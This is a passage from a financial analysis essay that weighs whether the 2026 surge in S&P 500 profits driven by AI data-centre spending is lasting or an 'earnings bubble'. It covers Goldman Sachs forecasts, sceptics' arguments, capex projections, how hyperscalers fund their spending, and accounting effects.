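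Berezin and Joshi argue that the profits are real but temporary, and their argument doesn't depend on AI failing. The bears in the BCA debate called themselves "bullish on AI technology, bearish on AI profits" because they expected AI models to become interchangeable products with thin margins. In Joshi's version, competition is so intense that consumers get nearly all the benefit through lower prices.

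The writer Ed Zitron is the best-known advocate of the view that the AI business itself is unprofitable. The economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings argue in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026) that the gap between what the industry spends and what investors get back has widened since 2025, and that the revenue needed to close it now looks implausibly large. They expect investors to lose patience.

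| Claim | What should happen if it is true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Profits are overstated | Companies write down equipment or report rising costs, even while AI demand stays strong | Cash flow catches up with reported profit once capex stops growing |
| Profits are real but temporary | Suppliers' margins and then profits fall as shortages end, even while AI use grows | Shortages end and suppliers' profits hold up |
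| The AI business doesn't pay | Developers go on losing money as they grow, until investors stop funding them and orders collapse | Developers cover all their costs, including computing, from what customers pay |

These claims can conflict. If chip prices collapse, as Joshi expects, computing gets cheaper and AI developers find it easier to make money. NVIDIA could then lose much of its profit in the same years that Anthropic became solidly profitable, which would support Berezin's view and count against Zitron's. A developer's losses are also weak evidence about whether a hyperscaler has chosen the right depreciation period. Sceptics often present all three claims together, but evidence for one shouldn't automatically raise confidence in the others.

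### Whether the sceptics are early or wrong

Sceptics have warned about AI shares for years while profits kept rising. Fortune (2024) quoted Joshi as saying "We are in an AI bubble" in February 2024. NVIDIA was worth $1.7 trillion at the time and beat forecasts that week. GQG Partners, which manages $160 billion, started moving its funds out of AI shares in late 2024, and its returns have suffered. Bernstein and Cummings published their first warning in October 2025. By their count, the US stock market rose 15% over the next eleven months and AI companies' shares rose more than 25%.

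In the six months to July 2026, analysts raised their estimates of the next year's profits by almost 20%, and in November NVIDIA reported revenue about twice that of a year earlier. A Morningstar article first published in June objected that one would expect profits to weaken if there were an earnings bubble, but they were accelerating.

GQG portfolio manager Brian Kersmanc replies in Morningstar's *GQG* that real demand, huge investment and a belief that demand has no limit are all typical of a bubble, so strong chip orders "may actually be the strongest signs of it". The August Bloomberg column explains that this can go on for years because a growing bubble pays for the investment and the profits that made people believe in it. It cites Jeremy Grantham of GMO, who warned about technology shares in the late 1990s and was right, but years too early. Before the crash, GMO lost about a third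 of the money it managed.

Kersmanc is right that strong orders don't disprove a bubble, but they are evidence for one only if they are more likely in a bubble than in a lasting boom. Anyone would expect full order books in both cases, so they should barely change opinion. If strong orders confirmed a bubble and weak orders confirmed that it was bursting, no level of orders could count against it. His argument therefore depends on his other evidence, some of which is poor. For instance, he says that AI models stopped improving much after GPT-4, which is plainly wrong.

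Some sceptics have made predictions that can be proved wrong. The August column predicted that the bubble would probably burst before the end of 2027. Joshi expected capex to peak between late 2026 and mid-2027, and said he would change his mind if margins returned to normal without hurting profits. That is a good test because the optimists also expect margins to fall, but think higher sales will make up for it. Lamont's claim about growth forecasts can be checked in 2031.

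Berezin's claim is harder to test, because a prediction that a bubble will burst, but not imminently, can't be proved wrong on any particular date. He says he is watching indicators of AI demand, since share prices often fall before analysts' forecasts do. By early December 2026, shares in AI infrastructure companies had fallen sharply while US profits were still rising fast, which is the order he described. But shares sometimes fall and recover without a later drop in profits. Even within BCA, Felix Vezina-Poirier concluded in *The BCA Bull-Bear Clash*, after the July debate, that the bears might be right eventually, but that the burden of proof for expecting a fall within six months "remains high".

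Past bubbles give the sceptics some support. Evidence Investor describes research by Stolborg and Greenwood (2025) on shares that boomed and then crashed. At the peak, analysts forecast long-term profit growth of about 30% for these companies, double the market average, and they had not disagreed more as share prices rose. Fewer than 10% of press articles mentioned overvaluation or a bubble, even after the crash had begun. 2026 looks very different in that respect, since newspapers constantly discussed an AI bubble and fund managers surveyed by Bank of America named it as their biggest worry. But the fund managers were worried about share prices, and analysts were still raising their profit forecasts.

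## The case that profit growth will slow without collapsing

Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, expects profits to keep growing after 2026, but more slowly. On 18 September 2026, about six weeks after Oppenheimer's note, Snider's team called fears of an earnings bubble overblown. The team agrees with the sceptics that the boost from capex will fade, but doesn't think profits have to fall as a result.

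### The September argument

S&P 500 companies' profits grew by about 30% in each of the year's first two quarters, one of the strongest runs on record, according to 钛媒体's *高盛策略师淡化美企“盈利泡沫”担忧，料标普500指数一年内升至8700点*. Snider expected a gentle slowdown from there, partly because the US economy was on course to grow at a rate above 3% in the third quarter, reports 财联社, a Chinese financial news agency. He accepted that fiscal stimulus was wearing off and energy had become more expensive. But he expected demand for computing and the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, to keep rising into 2027.

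Profit growth had also spread well beyond technology. The median S&P 500 company, the one in the middle when all 500 are ranked by growth, had raised its profit by 14%. NVIDIA's enormous gains can't pull that figure up. This is probably his best evidence, although AI still affects the median because many industrial companies and utilities sell to data centres.

Snider expected capex to keep rising while its boost to profit growth faded. Consensus estimates in Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026), published in May, put spending by the largest hyperscalers at $754 billion in 2026, up 83% from about $412 billion, and at $905 billion in 2027. The annual increase would shrink from $342 billion to $151 billion. A supplier whose sales follow capex would sell 83% more in 2026 and 20% more in 2027. If its prices and costs held steady, it would still earn record profits in 2027.

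Sceptics answer that prices won't hold. Snider's team now partly agrees, since its December forecast gives narrower chip margins as one reason for slower profit growth in 2028.

International Business Times' *There Is Talk In The Markets About An 'Earnings Bubble.'* (2026) says that in the September note Snider's team expected profits to grow by 19% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, but these rates may be the consensus forecast rather than Snider's own. 钛媒体's summary of the note gives no yearly rates, only a gradual slowdown, and Goldman's later forecasts were lower. In December the team expected 2028 earnings of $460 a share, 11% more than in 2027, while the consensus was $499, according to 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点* (2026). If earnings start at $275 in 2025 and grow by 30% in 2026, then 19% and 17% growth takes them to about $498 in 2028, close to that consensus.

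He also predicted that the S&P 500 would rise 14% in a year, to about 8,700. He expected nearly all of the gain to come from higher profits rather than higher valuations, so the target depends on the profit forecast.

### What the June article established

Snider had set out part of this case on 9 June in a *Financial Times* column, *Earnings, not valuations, are fuelling the US stock market* (FT中文网). The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, had just fallen 5% in a day. He pointed out that the S&P 500 had risen about 10% since January, while forecasts of profit over the next twelve months had risen 15%. The forward P/E had therefore slipped from 22 to 21 (22 × 1.10 ÷ 1.15 = 21). Shares in the companies supplying the AI build-out had risen 33%, and forecasts of their profits 30%.

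First-quarter profits, excluding some one-off gains, rose 18%. Outside the technology giants, the median company's profit rose 14%. Snider called this the strongest quarter in over a decade, apart from the 2018 tax cuts and the 2021 reopening after Covid.

All this is good evidence that rising multiples didn't drive the rally, though by Goldman's count the forward P/E of 21 was higher than 88% of readings over the previous 40 years. But prices and profit forecasts would also rise together in an earnings bubble, so the column's argument mostly counters fears of a repeat of 1999.

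Snider seems to have known this. In June, he wrote that the critical question was whether the boost from AI spending would fade "before the returns on those investments become visible", and that a smooth transition was "not guaranteed". His concern was similar to the one Oppenheimer raised in August.

### His answers to three worries

In an interview that 财联社's *高盛反驳AI泡沫3大担忧* (2026) reported on 2 July, Snider addressed the common worry that a hyperscaler might suddenly cut its capex, see its share price jump, and prompt the others to follow. He thought the risk was small, but in April he had himself given investors a reason to reward such a cut. Goldman Sachs' *US Stocks Are Forecast to Rise 6% in 2026* (2026) reports his view that AI suppliers would remain the clearest opportunity until the hyperscalers could show both faster revenue growth and slower capital spending. A chief executive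 could take that as advice to spend less. So far no big spender has cut enough to test this.

People also worried that AI shares looked too cheap for their growth, which suggested that investors didn't trust the profits. Snider found it odd that investors treated both high and low valuations as warnings. He said pessimistic views always reassured him, because they meant that share prices still included some reward for risk, and that the time to worry was when everyone was optimistic. He has a point about investors who are alarmed by any valuation, but by Molodovsky's arithmetic a low multiple can also be a sign of peak profits.

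The last worry was that valuation measures disagreed. CAPE was close to its dot-com and 2021 peaks, but the forward P/E was lower than a year earlier even though the S&P 500 had gained more than 20%. Snider preferred the forward P/E and concluded that profits were still driving the market. That preference assumes analysts' forecasts are reliable, which sceptics doubt.

In the same interview, Snider recommended AI infrastructure shares because they were relatively cheap. Times of Oman's *S&P 500 earnings growth projected to slow to 11% in 2027* (2026) reports that investors had been marking down these companies' valuations since June. Snider was right about profits in 2026, but that didn't protect people who bought the shares from the fall in valuations.

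### How Goldman's forecast kept rising

Snider's team started with a much lower forecast. In December 2025 it expected S&P 500 earnings per share to grow by 12% in 2026 and 10% in 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman’s Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025). It kept those rates until the end of April. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs has a bullish message on the S&P 500* gives the dollar amounts as $309 for 2026 and $342 for 2027, compared with $275 in 2025. A month later the team had doubled its growth forecast for 2026.

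| Goldman forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | EPS in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to April 2026 | 12% | 10% | $342 |
| Late May 2026 | 24% | 13% | $385 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 32% | 16% | about $421 |
| Late November 2026 | 36% | 11% | about $415 |
| December 2026 | about 30% | 18% | about $414 |

(The amounts marked "about" follow from the growth rates and the other published figures. The mid-November rates come from Goldman's portfolio strategists and the late-November ones from its markets outlook for 2027.)

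The last three rows lead to almost the same profit in 2027 despite their different growth rates. They probably differ in how they treat stake gains, which companies book when their holdings in businesses such as AI developers rise in value. Including these gains raises profit in 2026 and lowers growth in 2027, and the December rates leave them out. Figures for single quarters have the same problem. 钛媒体's report puts second-quarter profit growth at about 30%, while wallstreetONLINE's *Gewinnfeuerwerk an der Wall Street* (2026) puts it at 51% and adds that Goldman warned of one-off effects.

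AI spending accounts for much of the May upgrade. In April, Goldman attributed about 40% of the year's 12% profit growth, or roughly 5 percentage points, to AI investment. In May, it attributed about half of a 24% rise, or 12 points, to AI infrastructure companies. The contribution from the rest of the market also rose, from about 7 points to 12.

Snider's January outlook, Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Expected to Rally 12% This Year* (2026), got some of the reasons wrong. He expected capex growth to slow in 2026 from nearly 70% in 2025, but by May analysts expected 83%. Goldman's economists also forecast two interest-rate cuts, and Snider thought a tougher Federal Reserve unlikely, but the Fed raised rates in September. Profits still beat his forecast, largely because the hyperscalers spent far more than he had expected. He has now predicted slower capex growth for two years in a row, and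 the first prediction was too cautious.

### Why the upgrades fit both views

Analysts usually start out too optimistic and cut their forecasts later, as Lamont's figures show. In 2026 they raised their forecasts instead, and companies then reported the profits analysts had predicted. Snider also noted in June that upgrades outnumbered downgrades in every sector. If the AI boom had been mostly talk, results would probably have disappointed by now and analysts would have lowered their forecasts.

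Rising forecasts are weaker evidence against Berezin, who thinks the profits are real but temporary, because he would also expect forecasts to rise until the orders stop. Goldman's breakdown of the upgrades fits his account well. Asianet Newsable reported that when the consensus forecast for 2027 was up 8% for the year, Goldman found it "flat" without AI infrastructure and energy companies. In April, a few large technology companies accounted for most of the recent upgrades.

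Analysts had already expected the other companies to grow, so their profits would still rise under unchanged forecasts. But those forecasts didn't improve, so most of the improvement in the profit outlook for 2027 came from AI spending and high energy prices, and neither is certain to last.

The size of the upgrades is also a reason to doubt that the slowdown will be as smooth as predicted. The team raised its growth forecast from 12% in late April to 24% in late May, which suggests that in April it had little idea how much the hyperscalers were about to add to profits. It may have just as little warning if the hyperscalers cut back.

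Goldman's mid-November forecast relies heavily on hyperscalers continuing to spend. 金融界's *AI资本开支见顶，全球股市盈利“换挡”! 高盛给出2027年三大主线* (2026) reports that Goldman expected their capex to add 12 percentage points to profit growth in 2026 and 9 in 2027. It forecast that total growth would halve from 32% to 16%, so capex accounts for only 3 of the 16 points lost. The rest probably comes from one-off gains dropping out and from higher depreciation and borrowing costs. Capex would supply more than half of profit growth in 2027, up from just over a third in 2026.

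AI's benefits to the companies that use it can't yet replace much of that. In May, Snider's team expected higher productivity from AI to add 0.4 percentage points to profit growth in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027, the same as it had assumed the previous December.

### Other optimists

Binky Chadha, who leads Deutsche Bank's equity strategists, reached a similar view in September. 财联社 reports that his team expected third-quarter profits to rise by about 30%, as in the second quarter, and 2027 earnings to rise by nearly 17%, to $420 a share. Goldman's 2027 forecast was almost the same. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both banks were looking at the same company results and capex plans.

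Chadha also noted that US shares had risen in the fourth quarter of 21 of the last 23 midterm election years, by 7% on average. That may help in guessing where the index will end the year, but not whether profits can last.

Deladerrière and Yavuz (2026), who help run share investments at Goldman's asset management business, gave a different reason for optimism in *Disruptive Technology*. They concluded from the latest results that profit growth was becoming broader and depended more on each company's own performance. If so, a fall in AI suppliers' profits would do less damage to the wider market. But broader growth reduces that risk only where the other companies don't also depend on data-centre orders.

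### Where Snider and Oppenheimer disagree

The two Goldman strategists agree on more than the headlines suggest. Neither sees a valuation bubble, and both think investors already doubt how long the profits will last. Snider has also raised concerns similar to Oppenheimer's. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that as spending and debt grow, "so do the necessary eventual profits". In June, his team warned that AI capex was eroding the record profitability that had supported high share prices, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability*. Oppenheimer emphasized cash flow more.

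They were also writing about different groups of companies, Oppenheimer about the technology sector and Snider about the whole S&P 500. Suppose AI suppliers earned $15 of every $100 of the index's profit, and their profit then fell by a third. If the other companies increased their $85 by 10%, the index's profit would still grow by 3.5%. Oppenheimer's fear would have come true for the suppliers, but Snider would still be right that the index's profits wouldn't collapse.

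Part of the remaining disagreement is over what "earnings bubble" means. According to 财联社, Snider took it to mean that profits were about to crash. But profits can be far above a sustainable level without crashing. If they are 30% above that level, and it grows by 7% a year, they could stay flat for four years while it catches up. Shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would still do badly.

But Snider's team forecasts further profit growth from the 2026 level, which makes sense only if most of that level can last. Oppenheimer's "may be" leaves open the possibility that it can't, so the two disagree, though narrowly. Goldman's November outlook contains both positions. It forecast 11% profit growth in 2027, but said the key question was whether markets had correctly judged how much of the recent acceleration in profits "will prove persistent".

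### Goldman's interest in the answer

Goldman's interest in keeping clients invested applies to Snider as much as to Oppenheimer. In May Snider appeared on a panel at a Goldman event for financial advisers, where the message was that corporate profits were strong, according to InvestmentNews' *Advisors can bask in the glow of ‘remarkable’ and ‘extraordinary’ corporate earnings* (2026). Deladerrière and Yavuz end their article by praising active stock selection, a service Goldman sells, and the article is followed by an invitation to contact the bank.

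This is a reason to check Snider's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. Oppenheimer raised the possibility of an earnings bubble anyway. An analyst who wanted to talk up shares would also probably forecast too much profit, but Snider's forecast for 2026 was far too low. Some sceptics have money at stake too, and GQG's results will look much better if AI shares fall.

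## How much profit depends on AI spending and how long it can last

Ben Snider's team at Goldman Sachs estimates that spending on AI data centres accounts for about half of the profit growth of S&P 500 companies in 2026. Snider expects that boost to fade gradually, while Peter Berezin expects the profits to disappear when the orders stop. They disagree about how long the buyers will keep spending and how far profits would fall if the spending stopped, so they could agree on every figure for 2026 and still disagree about 2028.

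### What "half of profit growth" means

The team starts with the companies that benefit from the spending and adds up their profit growth. Goldman Sachs lists chip companies as the main direct beneficiaries, with some technology hardware companies, industrial companies and utilities also getting a large boost. How much such a group adds to the growth of the whole index depends on its size as well as its own growth:

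contribution = group's share of last year's index profit × growth in the group's profit

In early December 2026, the consensus was that these companies' profits would grow by 106% in 2026, while Snider expected the index's profits to grow by about 30%. To supply half of that growth, or 15 percentage points, the group must have earned about 14% of the index's profit in 2025 (15 ÷ 106%). Even after its profits doubled, the group would earn only about 22% of the index's profit in 2026, although AI spending on its products would account for half of the index's growth.

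Goldman's "about half" sometimes refers to a larger group of companies. Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports that S&P 500 profits grew by 31% in the second quarter, excluding stake gains. AI infrastructure companies, here including the hyperscalers, supplied roughly half of that growth, and their own profits grew by 54%. To contribute that much at this slower rate, they must have earned nearly 29% of the index's profit a year earlier, which means they earned about a third by mid-2026.

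The method can overstate or understate AI's contribution to profits. It attributes all of a utility's profit growth to AI, even the part that comes from households. It also leaves out the costs of the boom, such as the hyperscalers' depreciation and interest, which reduce profits elsewhere in the index. But it misses indirect gains too, such as those of a bank that lends to a data-centre builder. Carson Group's *Big Tech Capex Plans Are Ballooning* treats all private investment as a source of corporate profit, because one company's spending is another's revenue. That is sound economics, but it doesn't show what percentage of profit comes from AI.

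Oppenheimer's team at Goldman gave a different estimate in November, attributing 12 of 32 percentage points of growth in 2026 (38%) to hyperscalers' capex. The estimates probably differ partly because other companies build data centres too. Schwab Asset Management's *AI Investment Cycle* sorts growth by sector and finds that information technology supplied more than half of it. But that sector includes software companies that sell nothing to data centres, and excludes the utilities and builders that do. A fair range for the share of growth that depends on AI spending is a third to a half.

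### Why flat spending stops growth but not profit

A supplier's profit depends on how much its customers spend this year. The growth in its profit depends on how much more they spend than last year. Suppose suppliers earn $14 of every $100 of the index's profit, their profit rises and falls in line with capex, and all other companies grow by 8% a year. Capex rises by 80%, then by 40%, then not at all, and finally falls by 30%:

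| Year | Capex | Change in capex | Suppliers' profit | Other companies' profit | Growth in total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | | $14 | $86 | |
| 1 | $180 | +80% | $25 | $93 | 18% |
| 2 | $252 | +40% | $35 | $100 | 15% |
| 3 | $252 | 0% | $35 | $108 | 6% |
| 4 | $176 | −30% | $25 | $117 | −1% |

In the third year suppliers' profits stay flat, so they add nothing to total profit growth, which drops from 15% to 6% even though no one cuts capex. In the fourth year a 30% cut in capex makes total profit fall slightly, although suppliers still earn 76% more than at the start.

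The real slowdown could be sharper than the one in the table's third year. The hyperscalers' depreciation keeps rising for some time after capex levels off, because each year's new equipment adds to the charge. 赵 reports that in September Snider gave this as one reason the boost to profits would weaken in 2027 even if capex kept growing. Companies that sell chip-making machinery are also more exposed than the table suggests, since a chipmaker with steady orders needs few new factories.

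### How much the hyperscalers are expected to spend

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated capital spending. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs put the consensus forecast for the largest hyperscalers' 2026 spending at $527 billion. By spring it was $670 billion, with $130 billion of the increase coming in a single quarter, according to Goldman Sachs. It reached $754 billion in May. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $777 billion, and another Goldman Sachs article gives about $800 billion. The estimate has risen by about half in roughly a year.

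Forecasts for AI spending in 2027 also rose. The consensus went from $905 billion in May to about $920 billion in June, according to the Miami Herald. That month, Goldman's Ryan Hammond said analysts were still far too cautious and that the total could reach $1.4 trillion, as 金融界's *高盛高呼市场太保守！2027年AI支出或飙至1.4万亿美元，力挺标普500年底剑指8000点* (2026) reports. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) gave a forecast close to Hammond's upper figure.

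Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs sees earnings growth driving S&P 500 higher* also summarises Goldman's comparison of AI with earlier investment booms. If AI added 2–3% of GDP to investment, as railways and cars once did, hyperscalers' capex might grow by about 45% in 2027, from $754 billion to about $1.1 trillion. Analysts expected growth of 22%. The comparison makes $1.1 trillion plausible, but it doesn't show when the spending will stop.

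| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, late 2025 | Largest US hyperscalers | $527 billion | |
| Consensus, May 2026 | Largest US hyperscalers | $754 billion | $905 billion |
| Hammond, June 2026 | Largest US hyperscalers | | up to $1.4 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings, August 2026 | Hyperscalers | | over $1.3 trillion |
| Consensus in Vanguard's chart | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
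| Goldman, November 2026 | AI investment worldwide | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The last row uses a different measure, because hyperscalers' capex leaves out private companies and most of Asia and includes some spending unrelated to AI. Goldman's economists adjust for this, and their November figures, in EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026), imply growth of 64% in 2027. The Swiss bank UBS expected only about $1.4 trillion that year, according to 赵. Goldman also expected the yearly increase in AI investment to peak, relative to GDP, in the first half of 2027. If so, spending would keep rising after that, but by less each year relative to GDP.

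Orders for 2027 look solid, judging by suppliers' latest results. NVIDIA had $390 billion of supply commitments in November, which means it was buying parts for much higher sales. But those commitments would become a burden if the sales didn't come.

The consensus forecast is that most of the jump in hyperscalers' yearly spending will happen by 2027, with almost no growth after that. In Vanguard's chart, spending reaches about $1.2 trillion in 2028, dips slightly in 2029 and returns to the same level in 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives a consensus of $5.3 trillion more capex by 2030, after $1.1 trillion in the past five years. Vanguard's yearly figures from 2026 to 2030 add up to nearly the same total, so S&P's figure is consistent with a plateau after 2027.

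Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* projects a smoother path for AI spending. Its baseline, which uses projections for NVIDIA from March 2026, rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. Annual growth slows from 32% in 2027 to 21% in 2028 and 4% in 2031. The bank's researchers also thought that shortages of power and other bottlenecks might prolong the build-out, which would mean lower near-term profits for suppliers but a longer run of orders.

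Forecasts for 2029 deserve little weight. Analysts who missed 2026 spending by half may be reluctant to forecast spending that companies haven't announced. Still, no baseline here has spending growing at close to its 2026 pace, so Snider has good reason to say that the boost to profit growth will fade. It is much less certain that spending will stay at its new level.

### Snider's December note

By early December, investors had started to worry about this. 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026) reports that Snider's team attributed the recent fall in share prices and valuation multiples to uncertainty about profits in 2028 and beyond. Most investors the team spoke to still believed that planned data centres would support spending and profits in 2027. But they doubted whether companies could keep investing at that rate in 2028, and whether chipmakers could stay as profitable once competition and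 supply increased.

The team forecast growth in earnings per share of about 30% in 2026, 18% in 2027 and 11% in 2028, leaving out stake gains. (EconoTimes says that Goldman's November rates of 36% and 11% for the first two years leave them out too. That is probably a mistake, because those rates imply about $374 a share for 2026 and the December rates only about $351.)

Snider had already given the 2028 forecast of $460 a share in September. He expected chip margins to slip a little in 2028, and companies outside AI infrastructure to grow solidly but less than analysts thought. His forecast is 8% below the consensus of $499, which is an ordinary gap. 东方财富网 reports from the note that over the past 35 years, profits have typically come in 5% to 10% below what analysts expected two years earlier. Applying that discount to the consensus gives roughly Goldman's number without any assumptions about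 AI.

Like Snider, analysts assumed that the boost from AI spending would fade gradually. They expected profits at the companies that benefit from it to grow by 54% in 2027 and 26% in 2028, after growth of 106% in 2026. These rates are hard to reconcile with forecasts of capital spending. In Vanguard's chart, hyperscalers' spending grows by about 42% in 2027 and 9% in 2028, so suppliers' profits would have to grow almost three times as fast as their biggest customers' spending in 2028. Because the chart's figures are rounded, spending growth in 2028 could be as high as about 18%, but that is still below 26%.

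Suppliers could manage this if their margins widened, but Goldman expects chip margins to narrow. They could also sell more to other buyers, which Goldman's forecast for worldwide AI investment makes plausible. If neither happens, either the capex forecasts are too low, as they have been for three years, or the profit forecasts are too high. Analysts who cover hyperscalers may make different assumptions from those who cover chipmakers, and an investor who uses the consensus for the whole index relies on both.

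The note also found that profit growth depended on very few companies. On consensus forecasts, the ten largest contributors would supply 68% of the index's growth in 2027 and 59% in 2028. For 2028 the largest were:

| Company | Share of expected S&P 500 profit growth in 2028 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 21% |
| Broadcom | 9% |
| Alphabet | 6% |
| Microsoft | 6% |
| Amazon | 6% |
| The other five of the top ten | about 11% |

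The figures reported in September suggest that the consensus is for the index's profits to grow by 17% in 2028. NVIDIA would account for about 3.5 percentage points of that, so if its profit stayed flat, the index's growth would drop to between 13% and 14%. The hyperscalers in the table are also NVIDIA's customers, so their contributions aren't independent of NVIDIA's. A cut in capex would immediately hurt NVIDIA and Broadcom but improve the cash flow of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

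As spending slows, the index will rely more on what companies earn from using and selling AI. Hyperscalers' cloud revenue growth had sped up in recent quarters, but analysts expected their profit growth to pick up very little. Snider's team estimated that companies using AI spent less than 0.5% of S&P 500 revenue on running the models. For a company that keeps 12% of its revenue as profit, a cost of 0.5% of revenue would lower profit by about 4%, unless AI saved money elsewhere or brought in new sales. Nearly 70% of respondents to a Goldman survey in May expected AI to increase their spending on security.

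### What happens if spending falls

According to the December note, the shortfall could be much larger if AI spending dropped sharply or chip margins returned to their historical average, but press accounts of the note give no profit figure for either case. 赵 reports that in Snider's September note, the team estimated that S&P 500 profits could be about 10% lower if chip prices fell because of weaker investment in AI infrastructure, greater supply or better technology.

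A 10% reduction would lower the 2028 forecast from $460 to $414, which is almost exactly Goldman's forecast for 2027. In Goldman's bad case, profits would therefore stop growing for a year. That would seriously disappoint investors who had bought shares expecting $499, but it would be much less severe than the crash that sceptics describe.

The scenario may be too mild. On the growth rates above, AI infrastructure companies would earn roughly $150 of the index's profit per share in 2028, so losing $46 would put their profits about 30% below forecast. In the earlier chipmaker example, a 20% fall in both prices and orders cut profit by 47%. If that happened to all AI infrastructure companies, the index would lose about $70 of profit per share, or 15%, and would earn less in 2028 than in 2027.

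But by the same arithmetic, Joachim Klement's trend line looks too pessimistic as a forecast of what AI alone could do. Current profits would have to fall by more than a third to return to his trend. AI infrastructure companies earn only about 22% of the index's profit in 2026, or about a third with the hyperscalers included. Even if all of those companies made no profit, the index would barely reach the trend. Getting there would take a broad recession, or a fall in the profits of companies that have little to do with data centres.

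Share prices could fall further than profits. In September 2025, Goldman warned that a major slowdown in AI investment could cut the S&P 500's valuation multiple by up to 20% (Edwards, 2025, *When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple*). In the December note, Snider's team thought a P/E of 17 would be reasonable if return on equity fell from its historic high to its ten-year average. That is 19% below the P/E of 21 in late May, although part of the drop had already happened by December. Combined with a 10% fall in profits, a 19% drop in the multiple would reduce share prices by 27%.

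Edwards also reported that analysts expected capex growth to slow in late 2025 or 2026. It accelerated instead, so an investor who acted on the 2025 warning would have been at least a year early.

### How the hyperscalers pay

Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that Snider and Hammond put the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at about 92% of their cash flow from operations, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. That left about 8% for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions. The consensus forecast for the spending was $667 billion at the time.

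Capex forecasts have since risen by more than $100 billion. In its report, S&P Global Ratings expected negative free operating cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027, which means they would have to pay for part of their spending with savings or outside funding.

If $667 billion was 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, that cash flow was about $725 billion. If it grows by 25% in 2027, it will reach about $905 billion. Capex of $1.1 trillion would then leave them about $200 billion short before paying any dividends, and capex of $1.3 trillion about $400 billion short. These shortfalls depend heavily on how fast cash flow grows.

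They can fill it by borrowing or selling shares. Analysts expected the hyperscalers to borrow more than $200 billion in 2026, and JP Morgan projects another $300 billion a year of AI and data-centre deals for the next five years, according to Carson Group. Interactive Brokers' *AI Capex Hits a Tipping Point as Investors Demand More Corporate Discipline* reports that secondary offerings, in which companies already on the stock market sell more shares, reached a five-year high in the second quarter of 2026 as hyperscalers raced to raise capital. These sales reduce existing shareholders' part of future profits.

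S&P Global Ratings adds that hyperscalers are increasingly using leases and guarantees. Under a lease, another company can borrow to build the data centre while the hyperscaler commits to years of rent. Under a guarantee, the hyperscaler promises to cover another borrower's debt if that borrower can't pay. Both let the hyperscaler expand without paying the full cost upfront, but they leave it with obligations that don't shrink if demand for AI falls.

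### Who could stop the spending

Hammond forecast up to $1.4 trillion on the assumption that strong cash flow and new investment-grade bonds would cover the cost. The hyperscalers have room to borrow. In November Goldman found that their net debt (debt minus cash) relative to shareholders' capital was far below the market average, 金融界 reports. Newsquawk reports that Goldman also expected US companies overall to buy back more shares than they issued, so the market could absorb the new supply.

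S&P Global reached a similar conclusion, even though it found that capex had passed its dot-com and pre-Great Recession peaks relative to depreciation. A high ratio means that companies are mostly adding equipment instead of replacing what wears out, so they could cut spending a long way before their existing capacity began to shrink. That makes suppliers' orders more vulnerable. But S&P Global found that the AI build-out had "not yet" developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com build-out fragile. The telecoms companies of the 1990s failed because they couldn't repay their loans, and a company with large profits and little debt is in less danger of that.

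Lenders are more likely to charge Microsoft or Alphabet more in 2027 than to refuse them money. In November, Oppenheimer named rising financing costs, along with depreciation, as pressures on companies' profits. In *Is AI infrastructure spending sustainable?*, Timothy Murray (2026) of the fund manager T. Rowe Price argues that rising capex and input costs are testing hyperscalers' ability to keep spending as free cash flow shrinks. When chips and memory become more expensive, a hyperscaler has to raise its budget to build what it had already planned. Some of the growth in capex therefore comes from higher prices and could reverse without anyone building less.

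Shareholders have been less patient than lenders. According to the Goldman article from late 2025, they were already moving out of AI infrastructure companies that borrowed to pay for capex while their operating profits were under pressure. On 11 June 2026, Oracle's shares fell more than 8% after it reported higher capex than expected, while chipmakers' shares rose on the same news. Investors evidently thought the spending was good for chipmakers but bad for Oracle. If Oracle responded to its shareholders by spending less, chipmakers would lose some of that revenue.

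A falling share price doesn't force a company to stop spending on AI. It makes selling new shares more expensive and paying staff in shares less attractive, but the hyperscalers get most of their money from other sources. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders also hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't easily replace the management. Executives could still decide that the returns are too low, and a few quarters of disappointing cloud revenue would probably persuade them more than a one-day fall in the market.

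On this evidence, the largest hyperscalers can probably pay for the spending expected in 2027. The weaker buyers are more of a concern. In the quarter NVIDIA reported in November, 44% of its data-centre revenue came from customers other than hyperscalers, and many of those customers have less cash and must borrow more. For example, EconoTimes reported that Goldman and Apollo were due to lead a proposed $40.2 billion sale of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the income of particular assets, to help fund SpaceX's AI build-out. If lenders lose confidence, borrowers like these will have trouble raising money before Microsoft does, and NVIDIA could lose orders while the hyperscalers are still spending as planned.

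## How much of reported profit comes from accounting

Reported profit now far exceeds free cash flow at the companies paying for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30%, but its capital spending was 121% of the cash its business generated, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Much of this gap arises because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Gains in the value of stakes in other companies also raise reported profit without bringing in cash.

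### Why steady spending lowers profit

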